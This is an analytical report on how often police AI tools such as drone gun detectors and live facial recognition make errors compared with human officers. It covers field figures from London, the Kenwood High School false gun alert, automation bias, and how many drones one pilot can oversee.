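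In Dumitru and Spînu's tests, checking several video frames prevented many errors, but not those that recurred in almost every frame. Their fire detector raised false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless clips. After they added filters and required the fire to persist over several frames, it did so on only 1 and still caught 23 of 24 real fires. They also had the software read each licence plate in several frames and take a vote among the readings, which raised the number of clips read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. The software misread the remaining plates in almost every frame, for instance by confusing a 5 with an S, so more votes could not help.

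The last two rows of the table are closer to how DFR drones are used today, which is to fly to places where somebody has already reported trouble. Guns are much more common among reported gunmen than among passers-by, so the same detector is far more useful here. But the people who prompt such calls often hold something that looks like a gun, so the final row assumes a higher false-alarm rate. The main danger also shifts to missed guns, because the detector misses 10 armed people in these cases, and an officer who trusts it would approach them expecting no gun.

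Software typically scores each possible weapon and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Lungo and Johnson point out in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real threats. Vendors or police agencies often set the threshold without telling the public, and cities that buy the same software can get quite different errors because their thresholds may differ. A person can also check the alerts, but that did not protect the Kenwood High School student whom police handcuffed after a camera system mistook his crisp packet for a gun.

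### Adding up weak signals

A system that waits for several suspicious signs before raising an alert can still flag innocent people. Pollanen (2025) shows how in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, using a hypothetical system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as having been near a crime scene. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator.

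Suppose a system checks people against 1,000 indicators, and an innocent person matches 5 of them on average. If the system flags anyone who matches 15 or more, an innocent person has about a 0.0226 per cent chance of being flagged, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the system instead flags only people who match 15 specific indicators chosen in advance, the chance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, which is effectively zero.

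Pollanen's result would apply to dispatch software that ranked people or vehicles by adding up plate readings, past incidents and locations, though his paper is not about drones. He says that beyond a certain scale, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. That claim is too strong for his own opening example, where raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would cut the expected number of false alerts from 226 to less than one.

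His argument is stronger for a system that keeps collecting data. If the indicators then doubled to 2,000, the threshold of 20 would produce about 3,450 false alerts. The police could raise the threshold again, but they would miss any offender who matched fewer indicators. The paper doesn't calculate how many they would miss, because it models only innocent people.

Pollanen also shows that heavier surveillance of a neighbourhood can produce disproportionately more false alerts. He compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people under a system with 100 indicators that flags anyone who matches three. In the less-watched neighbourhood, each indicator has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a given person, and the system flags about 1,400 people. In the other, the chance is 2 per cent, and the system flags about 32,300. Quadrupling the chance of each match produces about 23 times as many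 false alerts, even though the software applies the same rule to everyone. If drones film some districts more than others and software adds up the sightings, testing only the software for bias would miss this effect.

### Wrong matches from cameras on the ground

Live facial recognition in Britain has produced useful field figures, though from cameras on vans, lampposts and buildings rather than drones. The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The force scanned more than three million faces and had 10 false alerts, a rate it put at 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review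 over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 for "last year", perhaps because it counts a different twelve months.

A passer-by's chance of a wrong match, calculated by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, was about 1 in 300,000. An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the deployments. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1 per cent of them were wrong. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that police were not seeking to arrest most of the people the system flagged. This suggests roughly twice as many alerts as arrests, so the true share of wrong alerts may be nearer half of 1 per cent.

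Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, points out that even a correct match can lead police to stop somebody they have no reason to arrest. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes how officers in Victoria questioned a man after an alert and then let him go. Police said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions. The system matched the right man, so the stop does not count as an error.

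Other deployments had similar false alert rates but very different results. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests with one false alert. Police in Sussex reported 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

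| Deployment | Faces scanned | Successes | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 | about 3 |
| Croydon fixed cameras | 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 | about 2 |
| Rail stations, by June 2026 | over 330,000 | no correct alerts | 1 | about 3 |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 correct alerts | 0 | 0 |

The stations had about the same false alert rate per face as London as a whole, but their only alert was wrong. The most likely explanation is a low base rate, meaning that few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, though poorly placed cameras could also have missed some. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

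Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate. At London's false alert rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, so a system no better than London's would often produce none. The four results also leave out wanted people who walked past without an alert. A system can have very few false alerts because it is accurate or because its threshold is so high that it rarely alerts at all.

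### Who gets the false alerts?

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved black people. The force says that the sample is very small and that any imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time. If a quarter were, that would happen only about once in 2,400 times. By this simple test, the force's statement holds only if at least about half the people scanned were black. A different test could compare the false alerts with the make-up of the watchlist, because the software may be more likely to confuse people who look alike. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any disparity, but they justify investigating whether one exists.

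Laboratory tests suggest that the choice of facial recognition algorithm matters. Biometric Update reports that algorithms from NEC and Idemia did well in assessments by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, while an older one from Cognitec could produce disproportionate differences in results between demographic groups. London's Metropolitan Police use NEC's software and say the laboratory found no statistically significant bias in it, but critics dispute that analysis.

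The harm from a wrong match also varies. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to police figures in the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In 2024, police detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match. In the United States, police arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee after software wrongly connected her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Lungo and Johnson report that she spent months in jail.

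Police can make the same kind of mistake with recorded drone video. In Britain, an official inspection found that investigators did not always corroborate possible matches from recorded images before acting, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A false live alert can end in a short conversation because the officer can compare the person with the watchlist photograph, but after a false match from a recording, officers may go to somebody's home too confident in the match.

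### Recognising faces from the air

London's error rates for facial recognition do not apply to drones. Its cameras film people at fairly close range, and its watchlist of about 17,000 people consists mainly of custody photographs. Reuters reports that CCTV stills are not accurate enough to go on the list. A drone may have to compare those good photographs with a small, tilted and blurred image of a face.

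Nguyen and colleagues show that an older face-recognition model scored 99.13 per cent on a standard set of ground images, but only 16.78 per cent on drone video of people who cooperated and 4.95 per cent on video the drone filmed covertly. Another team's model scored 24.25 per cent on the cooperative footage, but 60.87 per cent on carefully cropped images of the faces. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from finding and framing the face before identification.

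A newer test also found that face recognition became less accurate as height increased, over a range of only two metres. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) tested software that had to pick the right person out of 11. It was correct 69.85 per cent of the time from a height of 3 metres, 50.62 per cent from 4 metres and 40.47 per cent from 5 metres. Those figures are for the original images, before the researchers used software to reconstruct a front view of each face.

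The images came from a collection called DroneFace. *BirdsEye-RU* (2026) explains that DroneFace's makers used a stationary wide-angle camera on a stick, not a drone, and photographed people who stood still with neutral expressions. Real flight adds movement and weather. But a police drone might do better in one respect, because a zoom lens lets it film from further away at a shallower angle. From 60 metres up and 200 metres away, it looks down at only about 17 degrees.

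These tests mostly measure how often software names a known person correctly, while London's figures count strangers whom it wrongly matches to a watchlist. Poor recognition from the air would not necessarily lead to many false alerts, because police could set a strict threshold and accept that the drone would miss most of the people they want. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alerts. To choose a threshold, a police force would need to film both people on the watchlist and strangers from its own drones, at the heights and in the light it expects when flying them.

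## Are machine errors better or worse than human errors?

A machine can make mistakes less often than a police officer and still do more harm, because it can check far more people and repeat the same mistake in every city that uses it. But its mistakes are easier to correct, since engineers can find a fault in the logs and fix it on every drone. To weigh these effects, a police force needs to know how often its own officers get the same task wrong, which is hard to find out.

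### The case for "better than a human"

Supporters of automation often argue that police should use a system as soon as it makes fewer errors than the officer it replaces. On this view, if software mistakes a phone for a gun less often than an officer does, every month of further testing leaves people exposed to the officer's higher error rate. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a similar complaint about driverless cars. He says people expect these cars to be flawless but quietly accept the record of human drivers. His comments appear in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a response to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

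This is a good argument against demanding perfection but a weaker one for using a particular machine, because it rests on the assumptions that somebody has measured the officer's error rate in the same conditions and that the machine will do only the officer's job.

### How often people get it wrong

Some of the clearest figures on human error come from face matching. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student in front of them. In about half the trials it showed somebody else, whom the experimenter had picked for looking similar. The officers were wrong 10 per cent of the time, rejecting 6 per cent of the genuine photographs and accepting 14 per cent of the false ones.

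The test was easier than the real job in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenter had to choose each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex. In a later test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs that included older pictures and official ID. Together they recognised only 70.9 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person. The officers did about as well as the students but took much longer.

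The passport officers had spent an average of more than eight years in the job, but long-serving officers were no more accurate than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Accuracy also varied widely between officers. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70 per cent on tests where guessing would get 50. Software that is more accurate than the average officer could therefore still be less accurate than the best ones, and a force might reduce its errors more cheaply by choosing more accurate people for the job.

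*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* similarly puts people's errors at up to 20 per cent, even with sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from the front. People also get worse at spotting mismatched faces during a long session or under time pressure, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. Software doesn't remove the problem if a person makes the final decision. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, trained passport officers made errors on about half the lists of possible matches that the software gave them.

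Much of the evidence on how well people judge whether somebody is armed comes from a video game that the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues devised. A man appears in a street scene holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone, and the player has less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In Denver, psychologists tested 124 local officers, 113 officers from around the country and 127 civilians. With 850 milliseconds to decide, the players pressed the wrong button in 4.7 per cent of trials and ran out of time in another 4.8 per cent. A further 31 officers and 45 civilians had only 630 milliseconds, and they pressed the wrong button in 16 per cent of trials and ran out of time in another 17 per cent.

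The officers were more accurate than the civilians in both versions. Their average scores in the faster game imply that, when they answered in time, they shot roughly 15 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot about 11 per cent of the armed ones. The civilians shot roughly 32 per cent of the unarmed men. The scoring rules encouraged shooting, because a player lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for not shooting an armed one. People also have a threshold for deciding to shoot, and different penalties would probably have produced a different mix of errors.

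The evidence on racial bias in these games is mixed. Denver's officers took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed black men than unarmed white men, but in the faster game they were no more inclined to shoot black men. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 German officers and 237 civilians on a version of the game with pictures of Arab and white men. Both groups were less likely to overlook a gun when an Arab man held it, but they made about as many errors with unarmed Arab men as with unarmed white men. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reported fewer errors with unarmed black men than with unarmed white men, the reverse of the usual result. Because the findings differ, a vendor could cite only the studies that support a claim that its software is less biased than the police.

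A game also leaves out most of what an officer deals with. The player is in no danger, has heard nothing from a dispatcher and can't step behind a car to gain time. The passport tests are no more like a drone pilot's job, which involves watching small, moving figures from above, sometimes for a long time.

Comparing error rates from different tasks can produce absurd results. The Metropolitan Police's face-recognition cameras wrongly flagged about 0.0003 per cent of the faces they scanned, while the passport officers accepted 14 per cent of false photographs. Dividing one figure by the other would make the software look more than 40,000 times better than a trained officer, but each officer was comparing a face with a deliberately chosen lookalike, while most Londoners who passed the cameras probably looked nothing like anyone on the watchlist. For a fair comparison, officers and software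 have to judge the same footage, and researchers have to count both false matches and missed matches.

### From error rates to harm

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how often police use the system and how much damage each mistake does. A standard formula for expected harm includes both:

Expected harm = number of uses × [base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm]

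The miss rate is a share of the real targets, and the false-positive rate is a share of everybody else.

Suppose officers check 1,000 people and wrongly stop 2 per cent of them, or 20 people. Because each drone check costs so little, the police use a drone to check 20,000 people and wrongly stop 0.5 per cent of them, or 100 people. The drone's error rate is a quarter of the officers', but its use leads to five times as many wrongful stops because the police check 20 times as many people.

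A supporter of the drone could fairly reply that this counts only the wrongful stops. The drone also finds wanted people whom the officers would never have checked. The formula can hide this benefit because it counts misses only among the people a system examines, so a police force that checked nobody would record no misses. A fairer comparison would start with the same 20,000 people in both cases and count any wanted person the officers didn't check as a miss.

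The table does this for two base rates. It assumes that the officers and the drone each miss 10 per cent of the wanted people they check.

| Invented case, with 20,000 people in the area | Wrongful stops | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wanted people, officers check 1,000 | 20 | 9 | 191 |
| 200 wanted people, drone checks everyone | 99 | 180 | 20 |
| 2 wanted people, officers check 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
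| 2 wanted people, drone checks everyone | 100 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With 200 wanted people in the area, the drone finds 171 more of them than the officers do and causes about 79 more wrongful stops. It therefore does less harm overall unless a wrongful stop is more than about twice as bad as missing a wanted person. With only 2 wanted people, the drone causes about 47 more wrongful stops for each extra person it finds. Many people might accept that many wrongful stops to catch somebody on the way to commit a murder, but few would to catch somebody who had skipped a court date.

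No accuracy test can supply these costs, because they depend on what people value and on what officers do after an alert.

More checks don't always cause a lot of harm. In London, a very low error rate kept the total to 10 false alerts in a year. A police force can also reduce wrongful stops without improving the software if it uses the system less often, for example by sending drones only to reported emergencies instead of having them scan every street they cross.

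### What an average hides

Two systems can have the same expected number of errors and still pose very different risks. Suppose 1,000 officers in different cities each see somebody holding an unusual phone case that looks like a gun, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being fooled. About 20 will be fooled, and the number will almost certainly be between 5 and 35.

Now suppose that 1,000 drones all run the same software, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a fault makes it mistake this phone case for a gun. The expected number of errors is still 20, but either all 1,000 drones make the mistake or none do. Statisticians call such errors correlated. They make a vendor's list of satisfied customers less reassuring, because 50 cities that run the same software have tested one product 50 times, and a fault that none of them has met yet could affect them all.

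Correlated errors can also fall repeatedly on one person. Suppose 1,000 commuters each walk past a camera 200 times a year, and one pass in every 1,000 produces a false alert. That makes 200 false alerts a year. If they fall at random, most commuters trigger none and hardly anybody triggers more than two. But if the software confuses one commuter with a wanted robber, he could trigger all 200, one every time he passes. An officer who had stopped him on Monday might recognise him on Tuesday, whereas the software would keep flagging him until somebody changed it.

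Human errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Stelter and colleagues found that bias against Arab men was spread across their police sample rather than confined to a few officers, and that the officers on average rated Arab faces as untrustworthy. A young Arab man may therefore meet the same suspicion from many different officers. Software could make this worse or better, but comparing average error rates would not show which.

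Machines also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile in 2003. The troops fired on its recommendation and killed both crew members. Nobody who could see the jet would have confused it with a missile, but the system worked from radar. The military had expected heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days of combat there were nine, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights. A missing communications suite and a failed identification signal also contributed to the shootdown.

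A police force could make a similar change without noticing if it bought a gun detector to check reports of gunmen and later used it to scan a festival, where almost everybody is unarmed. Supervisors and courts have long experience of tired, frightened or prejudiced officers and some idea of when to doubt an officer's account, but they have much less experience of judging when a gun detector might be wrong.

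### Faults that engineers can find and fix

If software mistakes a phone for a gun, engineers can replay the video, change the program and see whether the false alert disappears, whereas nobody can repeat the glance that led an officer to make the same mistake. Engineers can also run the new version on thousands of old recordings to check that it hasn't started missing real guns. A fault that every city shares is dangerous while nobody knows about it, but once a correction passes this test, every drone can have it the same night.

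People are harder to correct. Retraining a police force takes time, and the passport officers had already taken a face-matching course that didn't noticeably improve their accuracy. They also had years of practice, but little feedback to learn from.

The advantage of software depends on good records, though. Police must keep the video, including footage that produced no alert, and somebody must determine what the person was actually holding. An update also changes the system slightly. The new version might no longer mistake phones for guns but might begin to mistake umbrellas for rifles, so an error rate measured last year may no longer apply.

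Software doesn't feel fear or get tired. The error rate was higher in the faster shooting game, which suggests how much pressure can affect human judgement. Some people conclude that a machine would also shoot less, but that is a separate dispute. A drone pilot in an office is in no danger either, and much of the calm comes from watching through a remote camera. Police can have that benefit while a person still interprets the picture.

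### What driverless cars can teach the police

Driverless cars provide the best-developed comparison between machines and people in public places. In 2017, before there was much evidence from real roads, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued for early release in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled road deaths if driverless cars went on sale when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and if sales waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. People die in ordinary crashes during the wait, and driverless cars may improve sooner if they are already on the road.

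There is now much more evidence, mostly from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compares the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and the study found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

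Independent researchers have since found a smaller but still large advantage for driverless cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That was 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers. The driverless rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were relatively few crashes to count. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

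Some of the advantage comes from where and how the cars drive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that during the study Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering several companies, Jang (2026) finds that driverless crashes are less likely than human ones to injure anyone, but estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that gap.

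Jang also finds that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are about equally common. But Jang cites an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which vehicles with full or partial automation had accidents 5.25 times more frequently at dawn and dusk than matched human drivers. A police force that tested its drones only at midday could miss a similar weakness.

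A safety record also applies to one system, not to a whole technology. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Waymo's good results don't show that Autoware is safe, and good results for one company's drone wouldn't show that a competitor's drone is safe.

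Some critics think the human driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported the IIHS findings under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". The average for human drivers includes drunk and drowsy ones, so a machine can beat it and still do worse than a careful person. A police force's average also includes its worst officers. A machine that beat that average could still prevent many mistakes, but it would be strange to settle for that if better software or better-chosen staff could prevent more.

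### Why wrongful stops are harder to compare than crashes

The car researchers' method suits flying a drone. A police force can compare crashes per hour for automated and human pilots over the same streets, because crashes are easy to notice and the drone logs its flying time. If the automated drones crash less, there is a good case for using them early.

The method works less well for judgements about people, mainly because wrongful stops often go uncounted. Crashes are easier to count because they usually leave a damaged car and sometimes an insurance claim, yet IIHS estimates that around half still go unreported. A wrongful stop may leave no trace beyond the annoyance of the person stopped. The officer may record it as reasonable or not record it at all, and the person may never learn that a drone was involved.

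Missing records can reverse a comparison between officers and drones. In the invented example, officers wrongly stopped 2 per cent of the people they checked, and the drone caused wrongful stops for 0.5 per cent. Suppose the police record only one in five of the officers' mistakes but all of the drone's, because its software logs every alert. The officers' error rate then appears to be 0.4 per cent, which is lower than the drone's, although their true rate is four times as high.

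Car researchers had to correct for the same imbalance. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor crashes involving automated cars that few human drivers would report to the police. IIHS judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent of the 736 automated crashes it examined. Counting all of them would have made automated cars look more than four times as dangerous as they were.

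People also disagree about what counts as a wrongful stop. An officer may act reasonably on a false alert, or software may correctly identify a man the police have no reason to detain. A police force would have to decide whether such stops are wrongful before it started counting, or it could later choose whichever definition favoured the system it had bought.

The argument for early release also depends on the machine replacing a person. A driverless taxi largely makes journeys that somebody would otherwise have driven, so fewer crashes per mile should mean fewer crashes overall. A police drone, however, can make additional checks. If it checks 20 times as many people as officers do, its error rate per check must be about one-twentieth of theirs to keep the number of wrongful stops the same, so a 10 per cent improvement is far too small.

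Kalra and Groves's argument is also stronger if machines improve with use. Engineers can learn from a car crash because they know it happened. They can learn from a drone's false alert only if an officer reports that the "gun" was a phone, and they may never hear about a gun the software missed. A city that deploys a system early without collecting those reports accepts an immature system's mistakes and gives engineers little to learn from.

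## Does a human check make an imperfect system safe?

A human check protects people from a false alert only if the reviewer judges the alert correctly and the decision to cancel it reaches everyone who might act on it. In October 2025, officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, took about two minutes to cancel a school camera system's false report that a student had a gun. Police arrived 17 minutes later with guns drawn and handcuffed the student anyway.

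### The Kenwood High School alert

On 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert, flagged a possible gun in school security camera footage of him. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert staff review such alerts before school security staff receive them.

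The company's reviewers made the first human mistake. A spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that the reviewers forwarded the image within seconds because it looked very much like somebody holding a gun. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to a report by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Banner summarised in November 2025.

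All the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch at 7.21. That time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's system sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
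| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the crisp packet. The lawsuit says they handcuffed and searched all four boys.

Under the district's procedure, its safety department decides whether an alert is valid and contacts the police if it is. Principals receive alerts only to keep them informed. Kenwood's principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general's report says zooming in on a phone could lead someone to miss the cancellation, which came as another text. The principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach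 safety staff and spoken to county police, who told her officers had cleared the grounds.

The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, and then that administrators should deal directly with central security staff. If the district's own spokesperson was unsure of the rule, a principal could easily be unsure too. Investigators heard that the district had trained principals in person before it switched the system on, but received no attendance logs to confirm this.

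The students' lawyer gives a harsher account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. He says that the principal had photographs and video and overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on which account is right, but the remedy depends on it. A clearer message would help a principal who overlooked a cancellation, but it wouldn't stop one who disagreed with it and could still summon the police.

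The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targets students of colour, and found no bias. She or he reported that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender, and that it responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen, who is black, was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He doubts that the technology works properly on dark-skinned people, and he questions whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white boys.

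The finding doesn't fully answer either doubt. Software that takes no account of race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if poor light makes it harder to separate a dark hand from a dark object. Somebody would have to compare false-alert rates for different groups in front of the same cameras to find out. Davis's question about the principal concerns human judgement, so no test of the software could settle it.

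### What a working check needs

Kenwood's camera was fixed to a building, but the same sequence could happen with a drone. Software could flag a gun in the drone's video, and armed officers could already be on their way by the time a person in an operations room checks the alert.

The reviewers at Kenwood had enough time to check the alert. Drone pilots will also have enough time on many calls, because drones in the Montgomery County trial typically arrived several minutes before the patrol car. But when both a drone and officers went to a call, the officers arrived first about a quarter of the time. An alert on one of those calls would reach officers who were already facing the person, and they might act before anyone had checked it.

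A reviewer also needs evidence that the software didn't have. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff, the safety officials and the principal all relied on footage from the same camera, and they reached different conclusions. Drones can provide more evidence because they can zoom, change angle or wait. The Chula Vista pilot learned that a supposed handgun was a cigarette lighter by watching until the man lit a cigarette. A reviewer who sees only the frame that triggered the alert doesn't get that extra evidence.

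The safety officials had the authority to cancel the alert in Omnilert's system, but this didn't prevent anyone from calling the police. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, but a notice is of little use if the recipient is looking at a picture of an apparent gun on the same phone.

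Sending an alert to more people can make a false alarm more dangerous if each of them can start a response, rather than only stop one. Suppose each person who sees a false alert has a 10 per cent chance of believing it. If three people must all believe it before anyone calls the police, only one false alert in 1,000 leads to a call. If any one of 15 people can call, there is a 79 per cent chance that somebody will. These invented figures assume that people judge independently, but people who look at the same blurred image often make the same mistake.

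Alerting many people reduces the chance of missing a real gun. If each reviewer recognises a real gun 90 per cent of the time, requiring all three to agree would miss 27 per cent of real guns, while 15 people who could each raise the alarm would almost never miss one. Omnilert says that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", which is a reasonable view for a school, but it doesn't justify letting a cancelled alert continue to circulate.

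Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He apparently doesn't count toy guns as false positives, since he also described asking principals to identify flagged pupils, some of whom had been playing with toy weapons. His arrangement would probably have prevented the Kenwood arrest, but it depends on a small team being available whenever an alert arrives.

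Even a perfect reviewer can check only what the software flags. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the product behind the false alarm also failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. The software raised no alert there, so nobody had a chance to overrule it.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on false alerts and to stop looking for things the machine hasn't flagged.

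In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated monitor that was reliable but missed a few events. Students with the monitor noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed, whereas students without one noticed 97 per cent of the same events. A drone pilot who expects software to point out weapons might likewise overlook a gun they would have spotted unaided.

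Experts also accept wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct, but on only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped, but the experts still misclassified more than half of the scans where a human check was most needed. Passport officers also made many mistakes when they checked suggestions from face-recognition software, so police reviewers could have similar trouble.

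In the most relevant police experiment, reported in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), the criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 officers in a firearms simulator, where a man suddenly pulled out a phone. When a human dispatcher had said that the man appeared to have a gun, 62 per cent of the officers shot him. The figure was 28 per cent when the dispatcher had said nothing about an object, and 6 per cent when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone.

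Taylor's results strengthen the case for both drones and caution. A pilot who correctly reports that someone is holding a phone, not a gun, could prevent a shooting, which is what police say happens on calls like the one in Dallas. But if the pilot passes on a false alert about a gun, the officers may be far more likely to shoot than if they had no drone. The pilot should therefore tell the officers how good the evidence is, and whether a person has seen a weapon or only the software has detected one.

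Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* makes the stronger claim that 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives, but software that detects a replica gun may have worked correctly even if nobody needs the police. Either way, reviewers cancel nearly every alert, and somebody who has just cancelled 200 harmless alerts could easily cancel a real one.

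A confidence score can mislead reviewers. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's software gave the Kenwood alert a score of 90 per cent. A principal could take that to mean a nine-in-ten chance of a gun. But if fewer than 1 per cent of alerts need the police, the score can't mean that unless most other alerts have very low scores. It would be more useful to tell reviewers how often past alerts with the same score turned out to be guns.

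### One pilot and several drones

Standard US rules let a pilot command only one small drone at a time. A police force that wants one pilot to run several needs special permission from the FAA.

Vendors have a good argument for letting one pilot oversee several drones. The Metropolitan Police's nine drones go to about 200 incidents a week. If each flight lasted 20 minutes, an average of 0.4 drones would be in the air at any time, so if each drone had its own pilot, the pilots would spend most of the day waiting.

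The difficulty comes when several drones need attention at once. A common formula in robotics estimates how many machines one person can run:

Number of machines = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long its operator must then spend on it. If a drone on a pre-programmed route needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone, one pilot could run ten of them. A drone above a possible gunman has a neglect time close to zero, so the same pilot can run only one. Most drone-as-first-responder (DFR) flights are short trips followed by close watching, so the number of drones a pilot is permitted to run during the trip is a poor guide to how many the pilot can run safely at the scene.

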